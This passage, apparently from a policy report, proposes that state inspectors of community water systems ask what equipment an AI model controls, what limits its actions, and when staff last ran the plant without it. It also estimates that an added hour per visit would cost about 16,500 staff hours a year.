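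Even with good advice from headquarters, inspectors have to travel to each plant and spend time there, but a central pool of specialists can make those visits more useful. It could teach state inspectors to ask, on regular visits to water systems, which equipment a model controls, what limits its actions and when staff last ran the plant without it. An inspector who got a worrying answer could phone a specialist from the plant. Adding even one hour to these visits, which happen every three years, would take about 16,500 hours a year across the country's community water systems. That is roughly ten people's full-time work, excluding travel, and the states would have to pay for it.
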